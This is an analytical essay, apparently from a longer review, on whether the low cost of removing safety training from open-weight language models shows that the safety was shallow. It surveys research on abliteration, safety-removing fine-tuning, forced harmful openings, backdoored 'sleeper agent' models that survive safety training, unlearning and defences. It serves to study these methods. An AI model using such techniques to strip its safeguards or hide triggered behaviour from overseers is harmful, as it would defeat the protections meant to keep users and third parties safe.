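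An experiment could separate the two readings by giving the original and the edited model tasks in which nobody asks for anything harmful. An automated assistant might, for instance, have to arrange deliveries on a tight budget. It can save money with a shortcut that, in one version of the task, costs nobody anything and, in the other, leaves a third party without medicine. Everything else stays the same. If *p*₀ is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmless shortcut and *p*₁ the share in which it takes the harmful one, its sensitivity to harm is

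*S* = *p*₀ − *p*₁

The figures below are invented to show how the results would bear on the dispute.

| Model | Takes harmless shortcut | Takes harmful shortcut | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Edited, only a gate lost | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Edited, no longer moved by harm | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Both versions of the task are necessary because abliteration may change how bold a model is in general, as it made Fafuła's models more optimistic. In the second row, the edited model takes the harmful shortcut more often than the original only because it takes every shortcut more often. If the original model's sensitivity were already close to zero, it would have had no values of the kind this task measures for the edit to remove.

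The harm would have to be mild or indirect enough that the original model completes the task, or the experiment would only measure refusals again. Researchers could also delete the harmfulness direction from another copy of the model. If that lowered *S* but deleting the refusal direction did not, the model's representation of harm would be affecting its choices by some route other than refusal.

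## Whether what is cheap to instill is cheap to remove

A few dollars of computing will remove most refusals from an open-weight model. The explanation in the argument from low cost is that whatever is cheap to put into a model is cheap to take out. Refusals fit this rule, but the rule was drawn from them, so a better test is whether other cheaply added behaviours are as easy to remove.

People who want to make safety more durable often assume that a developer who puts more resources into safety, or starts earlier, will get safety that is harder to remove. This doesn't follow from the rule that what is easy to instill is easy to remove, so it needs its own evidence.

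### Safety as a small share of training

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave an early version of the rule soon after Qi and colleagues removed refusals with 10 to 100 examples. In *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, he says that developers add safety after pretraining, with "approximately thousands of times less compute". He thinks people will probably be able to undo the safety training as long as that remains true. He gives no figures to support the ratio, which is a rough estimate.

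Lambert compares the cost of safety training with the cost of pretraining, but this comparison doesn't include the cost of removal. A symmetry argument can provide an estimate. If a little training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, about as much training should teach it to answer them, thereby removing the refusals.

A behavior that is easy to instill is also easy to remove only if the remover knows which requests to train on and the model can already produce the answers. Refusals meet both conditions, because anyone can provoke one by asking for something harmful, and pretraining has usually given the model most of what it needs to answer.

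### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why a small share of training should be easy to undo. It treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The compression rate *γ* of a dataset is its encoded length divided by its original length. Training a model to predict text better lowers this rate.

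Some datasets are easier to compress than others, whatever the model. To compare them, Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate:

*N* = log *M* − *γ*

Here *M* is the number of different replies in the dataset after cutting each to a length the model can handle. If all *M* replies were equally likely, identifying one would take log *M* bits.

The theorem concerns three datasets. *D*₁ is large and stands for pretraining, *D*₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and *D*₃ is smaller still and stands for some later fine-tuning. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, and *l* the size of *D*₃ divided by the size of *D*₂. When *k* is very large and *l* very small,

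d*N*₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · d*N*₁/d*l*)

The symbol Θ means "in proportion to, for large *k*". As the fine-tuning data grow, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, and the gap between the two speeds widens in proportion to *k*. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiff spring stretches little and the soft one stretches a lot. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

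|*D*₁| · Δ*N*₁ ∝ |*D*₂| · Δ*N*₂

Suppose the pretraining set has 1,000,000 texts and the alignment set has 1,000, so *k* is 1,000. Fine-tuning then changes the normalized rate of the large set by 0.001. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the rate of the small set changes by 1,000,000 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 1. With an alignment set of 10,000 texts, the change would be 0.1. But the theorem doesn't fix the constant. In the proof, it depends on the distribution of the data and may be large. A constant of 100 would reduce the change in the small set's rate from 1 to 0.01.

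The published result also has an inconsistent sign. Because the definition subtracts the compression rate, a higher *N* should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression. Their argument must therefore depend on the relative sizes of the two changes.

Those sizes depend on an assumption by Ji and colleagues that the probabilities of replies in each dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few replies are very common and most are rare. They call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

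Suppose the large dataset consists of 1,000 copies of reply A and the small one of 10 copies of reply B. A model that fits the mixture perfectly gives A a probability of 1,000/1,010 and B a probability of 10/1,010. Adding one copy of a third reply lowers these to 1,000/1,011 and 10/1,011. Each copy of A or B then takes about 0.0014 more bits to encode, so the small dataset is affected no more than the large one. A smaller dataset is therefore not more fragile just because of its size. Its fragility also depends on how the replies in the datasets overlap.

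Finally, the theorem describes a model that learns from all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning happens after the other training. Only experiments can show whether the conclusion still holds in that case.

### Experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three parts and saved a copy of each model after each part. They then trained later copies to imitate the replies of earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate the replies of later ones. Training backwards gave lower error in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were sizeable (0.1589 against 0.2018 for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on TruthfulQA). The two errors measure the fit to different sets of replies, so the gaps may only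 mean that the earlier copies' replies were easier to imitate.

In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the training. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The models lost the trained behaviour quickly at first and then more slowly, as we would expect if they were returning to something close to their pretrained behaviour.

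The models with more positive training began with better scores, but fell faster and ended up worse. Training on ten times as many safe examples made the models less resistant, which counts against the idea that safety is fragile because developers use so few safe examples. The result also counts against the spring formula, in which a larger alignment set should make a model more resistant. Ji and colleagues attribute the rapid fall to the model's greater distance from its pretrained behaviour.

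The experiments on scale fit the theory better. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the positive behaviour faster at first. The researchers also compared copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Given the same later training, the copies with more pretraining lost the positive behaviour faster. The same trend appeared between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens. This comparison comes closest to testing Lambert's point directly, because the amount of alignment training stayed the same while its share of all training shrank. But the later copies had also learned more in general, which may have helped them pick up the negative examples faster.

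In another test, Ji and colleagues trained models on unfavourable film reviews first and favourable ones afterwards. The models reverted in this direction too, and larger models again reverted more readily. So elasticity, if real, isn't specific to alignment, and it should make lightly trained bad behaviour as easy to remove as lightly trained good behaviour.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

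Backdoors are one kind of bad behaviour that has proved hard to remove. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, and these models looked safe in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

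By Lambert's measure, adding any behaviour by fine-tuning takes little compute, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. Refusals and backdoors can both be added this way, but refusals can disappear during fine-tuning on harmless data, while some backdoors have outlasted safety training. A behaviour that takes little compute to instill is therefore not always easy to remove.

The backdoor probably survived safety training because the people doing the training did not know the trigger. If a trigger phrase occurs by chance in one prompt in a million, a safety dataset of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it even once. Training on prompts without the trigger changes the model's behaviour on prompts with it only to the extent that the gradients for the two kinds of prompt point the same way, and a backdoor that responds to a rare phrase may share little with ordinary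 behaviour.

A person removing refusals is in a much better position because they know which requests to try and can tell from each reply whether the removal worked. Someone who knew a backdoor's trigger could likewise train the model on prompts that contain it, and might remove the backdoor with little effort. The experiment is consistent with a narrower rule, that what takes little effort to instil takes little effort to remove for someone who can find it.

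### Building safety into pretraining

If safety is fragile because developers add it late and in small amounts, they could try adding it earlier. Lambert was doubtful, because developers want a helpful model first and a harmless one second. He wrote that showing safety could go into pretraining without making a model less helpful would be "about 10 times more astonishing" than another way of undoing fine-tuning.

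Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue for doing it anyway. They compare present practice to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose using existing models to rewrite the pretraining text as the experiences of a single narrator, who acquires knowledge and values together. For example, the model being trained would read about a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and why it deserves care, instead of an encyclopedia entry on forestry. They think a teacher model with fragile values is good enough to do the rewriting, because nobody would be trying to corrupt it while it worked.

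They predict that knowledge, skills and values will be much harder to separate in a model that learned this way, but the essay contains no experiments. It also acknowledges a commercial drawback, which is that companies want a pretrained model they can adapt to many purposes, and a model with built-in values might be harder to adapt. This drawback comes from the same property as the benefit, since whatever makes values hard to remove may also make them hard to correct.

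*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* offers some experimental evidence by comparing versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that differ in their pretraining data. One version was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Further versions were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary accounts. The developers added tags marking harmful text, examples of refusals, or both to the training data for these versions.

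The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after deleting a direction. GPT-5 classified the replies, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a small sample. Before the edit, the version trained only on safe and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other version, but it answered many of them afterwards. Refusals fell less in versions that were also trained with tags or examples of refusals. They fell least in the version with all the ingredients, which still refused most harmful requests after the edit.

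These results show that a model's refusal rate before an edit poorly predicts how many refusals will remain afterward. They are weaker evidence that early safety training is durable. With only 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the study reports no error bars. The study also concludes that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but it did not test a version trained that way. The version trained on examples of refusals was also trained on filtered and rewritten text.

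Among the comparison models, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 lost refusals, as expected, but Qwen3 14B lost none, even though it was not built with this safety pretraining. Qwen3's refusals may be unusually durable, or the edit may have missed the refusal direction. The second explanation is plausible because when Young edited Gemma 4, one edit did nothing and another removed nearly every refusal. The edit could also have missed the refusal direction in the more durable versions of SmolLM2.

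The study also varied the contents of the data while keeping model size the same. Its results can therefore suggest which kinds of data help, but they can't show whether putting more effort into instilling safety makes it harder to remove.

### Missing knowledge and lasting dispositions

Developers can also use pretraining to limit what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims in its subtitle that filtering pretraining data builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. Deleting a refusal direction lets a model give answers it already has. If the developer has removed every text about a dangerous technique from the training data, and the model can't work the technique out from what remains, deleting the direction exposes nothing useful.

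The symmetry argument fails here because its second condition is not met. Reversing the filtering means teaching the model the missing subject, which takes more than a few examples of compliance. The effort required depends on how much there is to learn and how hard the material is to obtain. Russinovich and colleagues suspected that their image model had this kind of gap in its knowledge.

Filtering may also make a safeguard harder to remove than to instill. A developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway only has to screen the text, which should take far less computing than the training itself. If the screening is thorough, it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that takes a lot of work to fill. For a model that already exists, filtering would require a new round of pretraining, so the computing needed to instill the safeguard depends on when the developer acts. The remover faces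 the same gap in either case.

A gap in knowledge is still different from a lasting disposition to avoid harm. Imagine one model that knows how to make a poison but declines to explain it, and another that would help but has never learned how. Neither gives the user instructions. If the user then supplies a technical document about the poison and asks for help following it, the first model may decline again, while the second tries to help. The second model's ignorance might persist through any amount of editing, but the user can get around it without changing the weights.

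Keeping specialist knowledge out of a model also doesn't prevent harms that don't require it. A model that can write a polite letter has nearly all the knowledge needed to write a threatening one. Developers can't filter out that ability without ruining the model, so they have to rely on the model's dispositions.

### Refusals trained to survive the edit

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning can make safety durable, at least against one kind of edit. This suggests that durable safety doesn't always require extensive training.

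The researchers suspected that refusals are easy to delete because they are short and formulaic. Chat models open nearly every refusal with the same few words, which could concentrate the signal in one direction. So they wrote longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request and explains the ethical reason. They mixed these with 5,711 ordinary examples and fine-tuned three models on the mix. Then, in each model, they deleted the most effective refusal direction they could find whose removal left the model reasonably coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

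| Model | Ordinary refusals, before edit | Ordinary refusals, after edit | Extended refusals, before edit | Extended refusals, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

After the edit, the ordinary models dropped 78 to 80 points, while the models with extended refusals dropped 3 to 9. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is inexpensive by the standards of model development, so the form of the training examples can greatly affect durability without making the training expensive.

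The edit also damaged the hardened models more than the ordinary ones. The hardened Llama 2's MMLU score fell by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary version, and only 89.1% of its replies were coherent, compared with 100% for the ordinary version. This fits the researchers' view that longer refusals tie safety more closely to the model's other abilities. The incoherent replies also make the refusal figures slightly less certain, because the judge classified replies as safe or unsafe and may have counted some incoherent ones as refusals.

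To explain the effect, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The edit reduced this distance in every model, but by a smaller proportion in the hardened ones. In the hardened version of the smallest Qwen model, the distance fell by 13.4%, compared with 37.8% in the ordinary version.

Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation well. After the edit, the distance was 83.28 in the ordinary version and 60.99 in the hardened one, yet the hardened version refused over four times as often. Distance alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses. The extended refusals may have spread the signal over more dimensions, as the researchers believe, or moved it somewhere this edit didn't reach.

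*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents a method intended to make the refusal direction hard to find. The method edits the weights to replace the activations that normally signal refusal with random substitutes, or aliases, and adjusts later parts of the model to process the aliases correctly. It needs no fine-tuning. The figures below are refusal scores, not percentages, and higher values mean more refusal.

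| Model | Before edit, undefended | After edit, undefended | Before edit, with aliases | After edit, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | 7.20 | −1.31 |

After the edit, Llama's score was 2.16 points higher with the aliases than without them, and Gemma's was 14.70 points higher. But Gemma's score also fell much further without the aliases. As a share of each model's fall, the aliases prevented about 45% of the loss in Llama and 63% in Gemma. Gemma still ended with a negative score, and Truong acknowledges that the edit partly succeeded.

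The protection also lowered Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%, even before any attack, while Llama's fell only from 70.2% to 68.8%. Truong tested only one form of attack, and notes that the method hides the refusal signal without strengthening it. A developer also has to apply it before first releasing the model, because anyone with an unprotected copy of the weights can edit that copy. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes another defence that edits the weights without fine-tuning, and it also relies on the attacker having to estimate the refusal direction by comparing two sets of requests.

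### What determines the cost of removal

A defence against one method may do nothing against another. If a remover has *n* methods available, with costs *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the cost of removal is the cost of the cheapest one that works:

*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Deleting a direction and fine-tuning each cost only a few dollars even for a model with 70 billion parameters, so a defence that blocked only the deletion would hardly change the price of removal. Defences against fine-tuning can likewise fail against other kinds of removal. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two and found that one largely failed in this way and the other partly did. The newer OLMo release in Young's tests had the same weakness.

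The effort each method takes depends partly on how much the remover knows. Backdoors survived because the people training against them didn't know what to look for. Truong's aliases are meant to put the attacker in the same position by hiding the mechanism of refusal. But a developer can't easily hide the refusals themselves from the people they are meant to stop, so the attacker still knows which requests the model refuses and can check whether each attempt worked.

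Safety behavior that is easy to instill is often easy to remove, perhaps because both also depend on what the model learned in pretraining. A few examples can teach a model to refuse if it already has a concept of harm and the words for declining, and a few more can undo that lesson if it also has the answers. On this account, pretraining explains why both are easy, and neither explains the other. Filtering the answers out of the pretraining data breaks this pattern, because the model then lacks them even if it stops refusing.

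The remaining factor is how much damage to the model the remover will accept. Where safety relies on the same parts of the model as useful abilities, removing it makes the model worse, as it did for Llama 2 with extended refusals. A company that wants to sell an uncensored model for programming would see that as a serious drawback. Someone who wants answers to a few dangerous questions might not care if the model gets worse at school mathematics, as long as it still answers those questions correctly.

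## Whether cheap removal means the safety was shallow

The next step in the argument from low cost is that safety must be shallow if it is cheap to remove. "Shallow" can mean at least four things. Safety training may change only the first few words of a reply, or it may depend on only a small part of the model's weights. It may suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge intact, or shape what the model writes without any connection to the model's goals, if it has any.

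Training can be shallow in one of these senses and not in another, so each needs its own evidence. Calling training shallow also implies that something else is deeper. The obvious comparison is with a model's abilities, such as writing and recalling facts, but some abilities are surprisingly easy to remove too.

### The first few words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had only been pretrained. The chat models' refusals were very uniform. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

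The researchers then made the base models start their replies with the same words. With no required opening, Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when the reply had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". People who begin a sentence like this rarely go on to help, and the base model had learned that pattern from ordinary text. So safety training can achieve most of its effect just by making such openings more likely.

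To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the chat model and the base model the same harmful answers, one token at a time. At each position, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. If the chat model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the base model gives it *q*(*v*), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, in bits, is

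*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log₂(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

where the sum covers all tokens. Suppose that only "I" and "Sure" are possible at the first position, that the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the base model gives each 0.5. Then *D* = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. If the two models give identical probabilities at a later position, *D* is zero there.

In both model families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. This leaves a gap, because the probability of a whole harmful reply is a product:

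*P*(reply) = *P*(first token) × *P*(rest, given the first token)

In the extreme case, training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives the reply on its own, but always completes it when given the first token. Llama 2 came fairly close to this. When its reply had to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful reply 42.1% of the time.

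### What deeper training changed

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a reply could start harmfully and switch to a refusal partway through. They mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. The table shows attack success rates on the 330 requests.

| Attack | Original Llama 2 | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
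| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training also increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens, so by this measure the model's safety had become deeper. Its scores on general tests hardly changed. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the safety, so easy removal is not a reliable sign that a model's safety is limited to the first few tokens.

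The opening tokens help explain why fine-tuning removes safety training so quickly. When the researchers trained the original Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest for the first few tokens of each answer, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. A penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens kept the rate after training to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. This penalty helps only when the developer controls the fine-tuning.

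### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training examples. People who write example replies for training don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, but once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written next.

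In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues look for the cause in the training gradients. The training loss adds up one term for each token of the reply. Every later token depends on the early ones, so the weights that matter for the early tokens receive gradients from many terms. A late token contributes little beyond its own term, and its gradient also has to pass through a longer context. Training therefore changes the opening of the reply a lot and later positions only slightly.

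This can't be the whole explanation. The same arithmetic applies to everything a language model learns by predicting tokens, including long proofs and programs. Qi and colleagues also got Llama 2 to refuse deep into a reply by changing the training examples while keeping the usual kind of loss, so training can evidently change the model's behavior at late positions.

Another experiment by Bach and colleagues shows that safety training did affect the later tokens, but too weakly to stop a harmful answer already under way. As Llama 3.1 8B generated text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. This cut the success rate of forced harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2% and changed scores on most general tests by a point or two. The adjustment only magnifies existing differences between the two models, so post-training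 must already have moved the later tokens in a safe direction.

### A small part of the weights

Wei and colleagues disabled Llama 2's refusals by removing less than 3% of its weights, which may suggest that safety is shallow in the second sense. But Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, can leave a model unable to produce meaningful text at all.

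According to Apple, where the researchers worked, a super weight produces one unusually large activation that persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. This suppresses the probability of very common words such as "the". Without the super weight, those words displace meaningful ones. Deleting Llama 7B's one super weight does much more damage than deleting thousands of its other unusually large weights.

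Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. In OLMo 7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. (A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) In five other models, deleting weights selected by size alone did nothing. They conclude that the effect is not universal, though those models may have super weights that this selection missed.

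Fragility varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA 8B, a model that doesn't generate text strictly from left to right, could only repeat itself after the largest component of its activations was deleted. The same edit reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only slightly.

A model's command of language draws on billions of weights, yet removing a single one, the super weight, can ruin it. This fragility doesn't make the ability superficial. Refusal may likewise draw on something much larger than the few weights or single direction whose removal disables it.

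Subramanian and colleagues also showed that the weights where a behaviour is easiest to break may be poor ones to train when building it. When they trained only the largest weights in OLMo 1B, including its super weights, accuracy on school science questions fell from about 61% to 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised it from about 61% to 64%. Finding where an edit removes refusals therefore doesn't reveal which weights training used to create them.

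Small changes to a model's weights can evidently redirect skills as well as refusals, at least when the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Using LoRA to train new weights equal to 0.16% of OLMo 1B's parameters on 2,251 questions raised the model's accuracy to about 67%, although it reached only 63% in another set of runs. Subramanian and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adjusting just 200 numbers brought a smaller language model to 90% of its full fine-tuning score on one task.

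### Knowledge that training only hides

The third sense of "shallow" fits refusals best, because removing them exposes knowledge that the model already had. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Samyak Jain and colleagues, who say that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities, which gives the illusion that the capabilities themselves have changed.

Developers have tried to go further with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the knowledge was really gone. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and the years in which they happened. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of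 another, so if the model could answer the remaining questions, the answers must still have been in its weights. They calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

On this dataset and two others that covered knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge. The retraining used only 628 questions.

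Other researchers have recovered unlearned facts without retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that did so by rephrasing the question or translating it into another language. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that common benchmarks miss knowledge that indirect questions can still recover. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds that a model can often infer an unlearned fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer gives a person's country of birth may still give the city. The paper proposes unlearning enough of the related facts to prevent the model from inferring the original one.

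Teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never acquired is much harder than getting it to reveal what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning can undo existing post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on data without texts on hazardous biology, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

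### Destroying, hiding and redirecting

These experiments affect a model's abilities in three different ways. Zeroing a super weight destroys an ability, so the model can no longer perform the task at all. Unlearning usually hides the ability, which stays in the weights but doesn't show in the replies. Fine-tuning can also redirect an ability, so that the model keeps using it but for a different purpose. Removing refusals is mostly redirection, because the model uses the same knowledge of language and chemistry to write an answer instead of a refusal.

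Difficulty can be compared only within one of these operations. Zeroing one weight is an even smaller edit than deleting a refusal direction, and it ends refusals too, because the model can no longer write one. But that doesn't show how deep the refusals were, and restoring that weight would repair the model completely. It would be equally misleading to compare the few dollars it takes to redirect refusals with the difficulty of erasing a fact permanently.

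Knowledge, like refusals, is easy to hide. In Deeb and Roger's main tests, two of the three methods sharply lowered the model's accuracy on the chosen facts while reducing its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The third method was closer to redirection, because it trained the model on wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and it lowered accuracy on the chosen facts less than the others did. Facts may therefore be harder to redirect than refusals, but the researchers trained the model on plain statements and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so some of the effect may not have carried over.

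The best evidence that post-training changes a model less deeply than pretraining comes from a fourth dataset, of invented people and their years of birth. Deeb and Roger taught the model these facts by fine-tuning, then tried to make it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of about 25%, so almost nothing was left to recover. The third method, which scrambles the model's activations, again only hid the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested this on only one dataset.

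Refusals also come mainly from post-training, so they may be just as easy to erase. But a random date of birth is unrelated to anything else the model learned, while refusals depend on a concept of harm that the model learned in pretraining. A similar experiment could test refusals directly. Researchers would retrain an abliterated model to refuse requests on some topics. If its refusals on other topics then returned sooner than they would in a model that never had safety training, that would mean the edit had only hidden them.

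### Restoring refusals

The cheapest way to restore an open-weight model's refusals is to download the original again. When only the altered copy is available, a small edit can bring many of them back. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reversed the idea of abliteration. They computed a refusal direction *s* from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and changed every weight matrix *W* that writes to the activations, so that its output for an input *x* became

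*W*′*x* = *Wx* + *α*(*m*·*x*)*s*

Here *m* is the average of the rows of *W*, and *α* sets the strength of the push along *s*. The change to each matrix has rank one, and the method needs no training.

The researchers tried this on four Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety. These models refused too rarely for the researchers to find a clear direction, so they added an instruction to reject harmful requests while computing the direction, then removed the instruction. The table shows the share of 550 harmful requests that received a safe reply.

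| Dolphin model | Before | After | After, with a direction computed without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Average scores on general tests changed by only about 0.2 points. The models could evidently still refuse when told to, so the fine-tuning had changed only the circumstances in which they did. Without the instruction, the method backfired in three of the four models.

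The restored refusals were also easy to get around. A single-direction edit made the Llama 3.1 model reply safely to every plain request, but one set of jailbreak prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 90.3% before the edit.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) is a more systematic comparison of removing and restoring refusals. The researchers removed refusals from four models with six fine-tuning methods, then tried to restore them in two, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Removal had a modest effect on general ability. The average score was 74.7 before removal and between 68.5 and 75.7 after, depending on the method. Restoration only partly succeeded and often reduced general ability somewhat.

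The most effective method for removing safety combined imitation of example replies with preference comparisons, and it was the only one that worked on Gemma 2. Direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons alone, was generally best at restoring Llama 3.1's safety, but it also reduced general ability the most.

The researchers trace this difference to the data. In the removal examples, every rejected reply is a stock refusal, so the training has one clear pattern to suppress. In the restoration examples, the preferred reply is only more harmless than the other, and safe replies vary widely. Part of the asymmetry may therefore arise because restoration asks for more, since teaching a model to be helpful and harmless is a broader task than teaching it to decline.

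Bad behaviour learned from a little fine-tuning can also be easy to reverse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied three models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow tasks, as in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. In most cases, a second round of fine-tuning on well-behaved examples left little misalignment, even when the examples came from a different task. If easy reversal shows that good behaviour was shallow, it also shows that this bad behaviour was shallow.

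### A setting or a commitment

A pessimist can accept all of this and still argue that a behaviour so easily switched on and off is a setting rather than a commitment. On this view, if a few dollars of training can make a model refuse or comply, nothing else in the model was keeping it to either behaviour. This is the fourth sense of "shallow", in which safety has no connection to the model's goals.

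*The Art of (Mis)alignment* put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of safety removal and restoration. Each removal tended to leave the model less unsafe than the previous removal had, and each restoration left it less safe than the previous restoration had. Its general ability also declined modestly. Safety therefore did not behave like an ordinary setting, which would return to the same two positions every time. But the drift looks more like cumulative damage from repeated changes than a tendency to keep either behaviour.

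A better objection is that we normally judge a commitment by how the person responds to temptation and pressure, not by whether someone could remove it by force. If a drug made an honest person lie, that wouldn't show that their honesty had been insincere. For a language model, jailbreaks are closer to temptation and pressure than abliteration is, because they leave the weights unchanged. The original Llama 2 did badly when it had to begin its replies with harmful text. Training on 256 examples made it do far better on this test, but didn't make its refusals much harder to train away. So a model can become more resistant to pressure without becoming much more resistant to editing.

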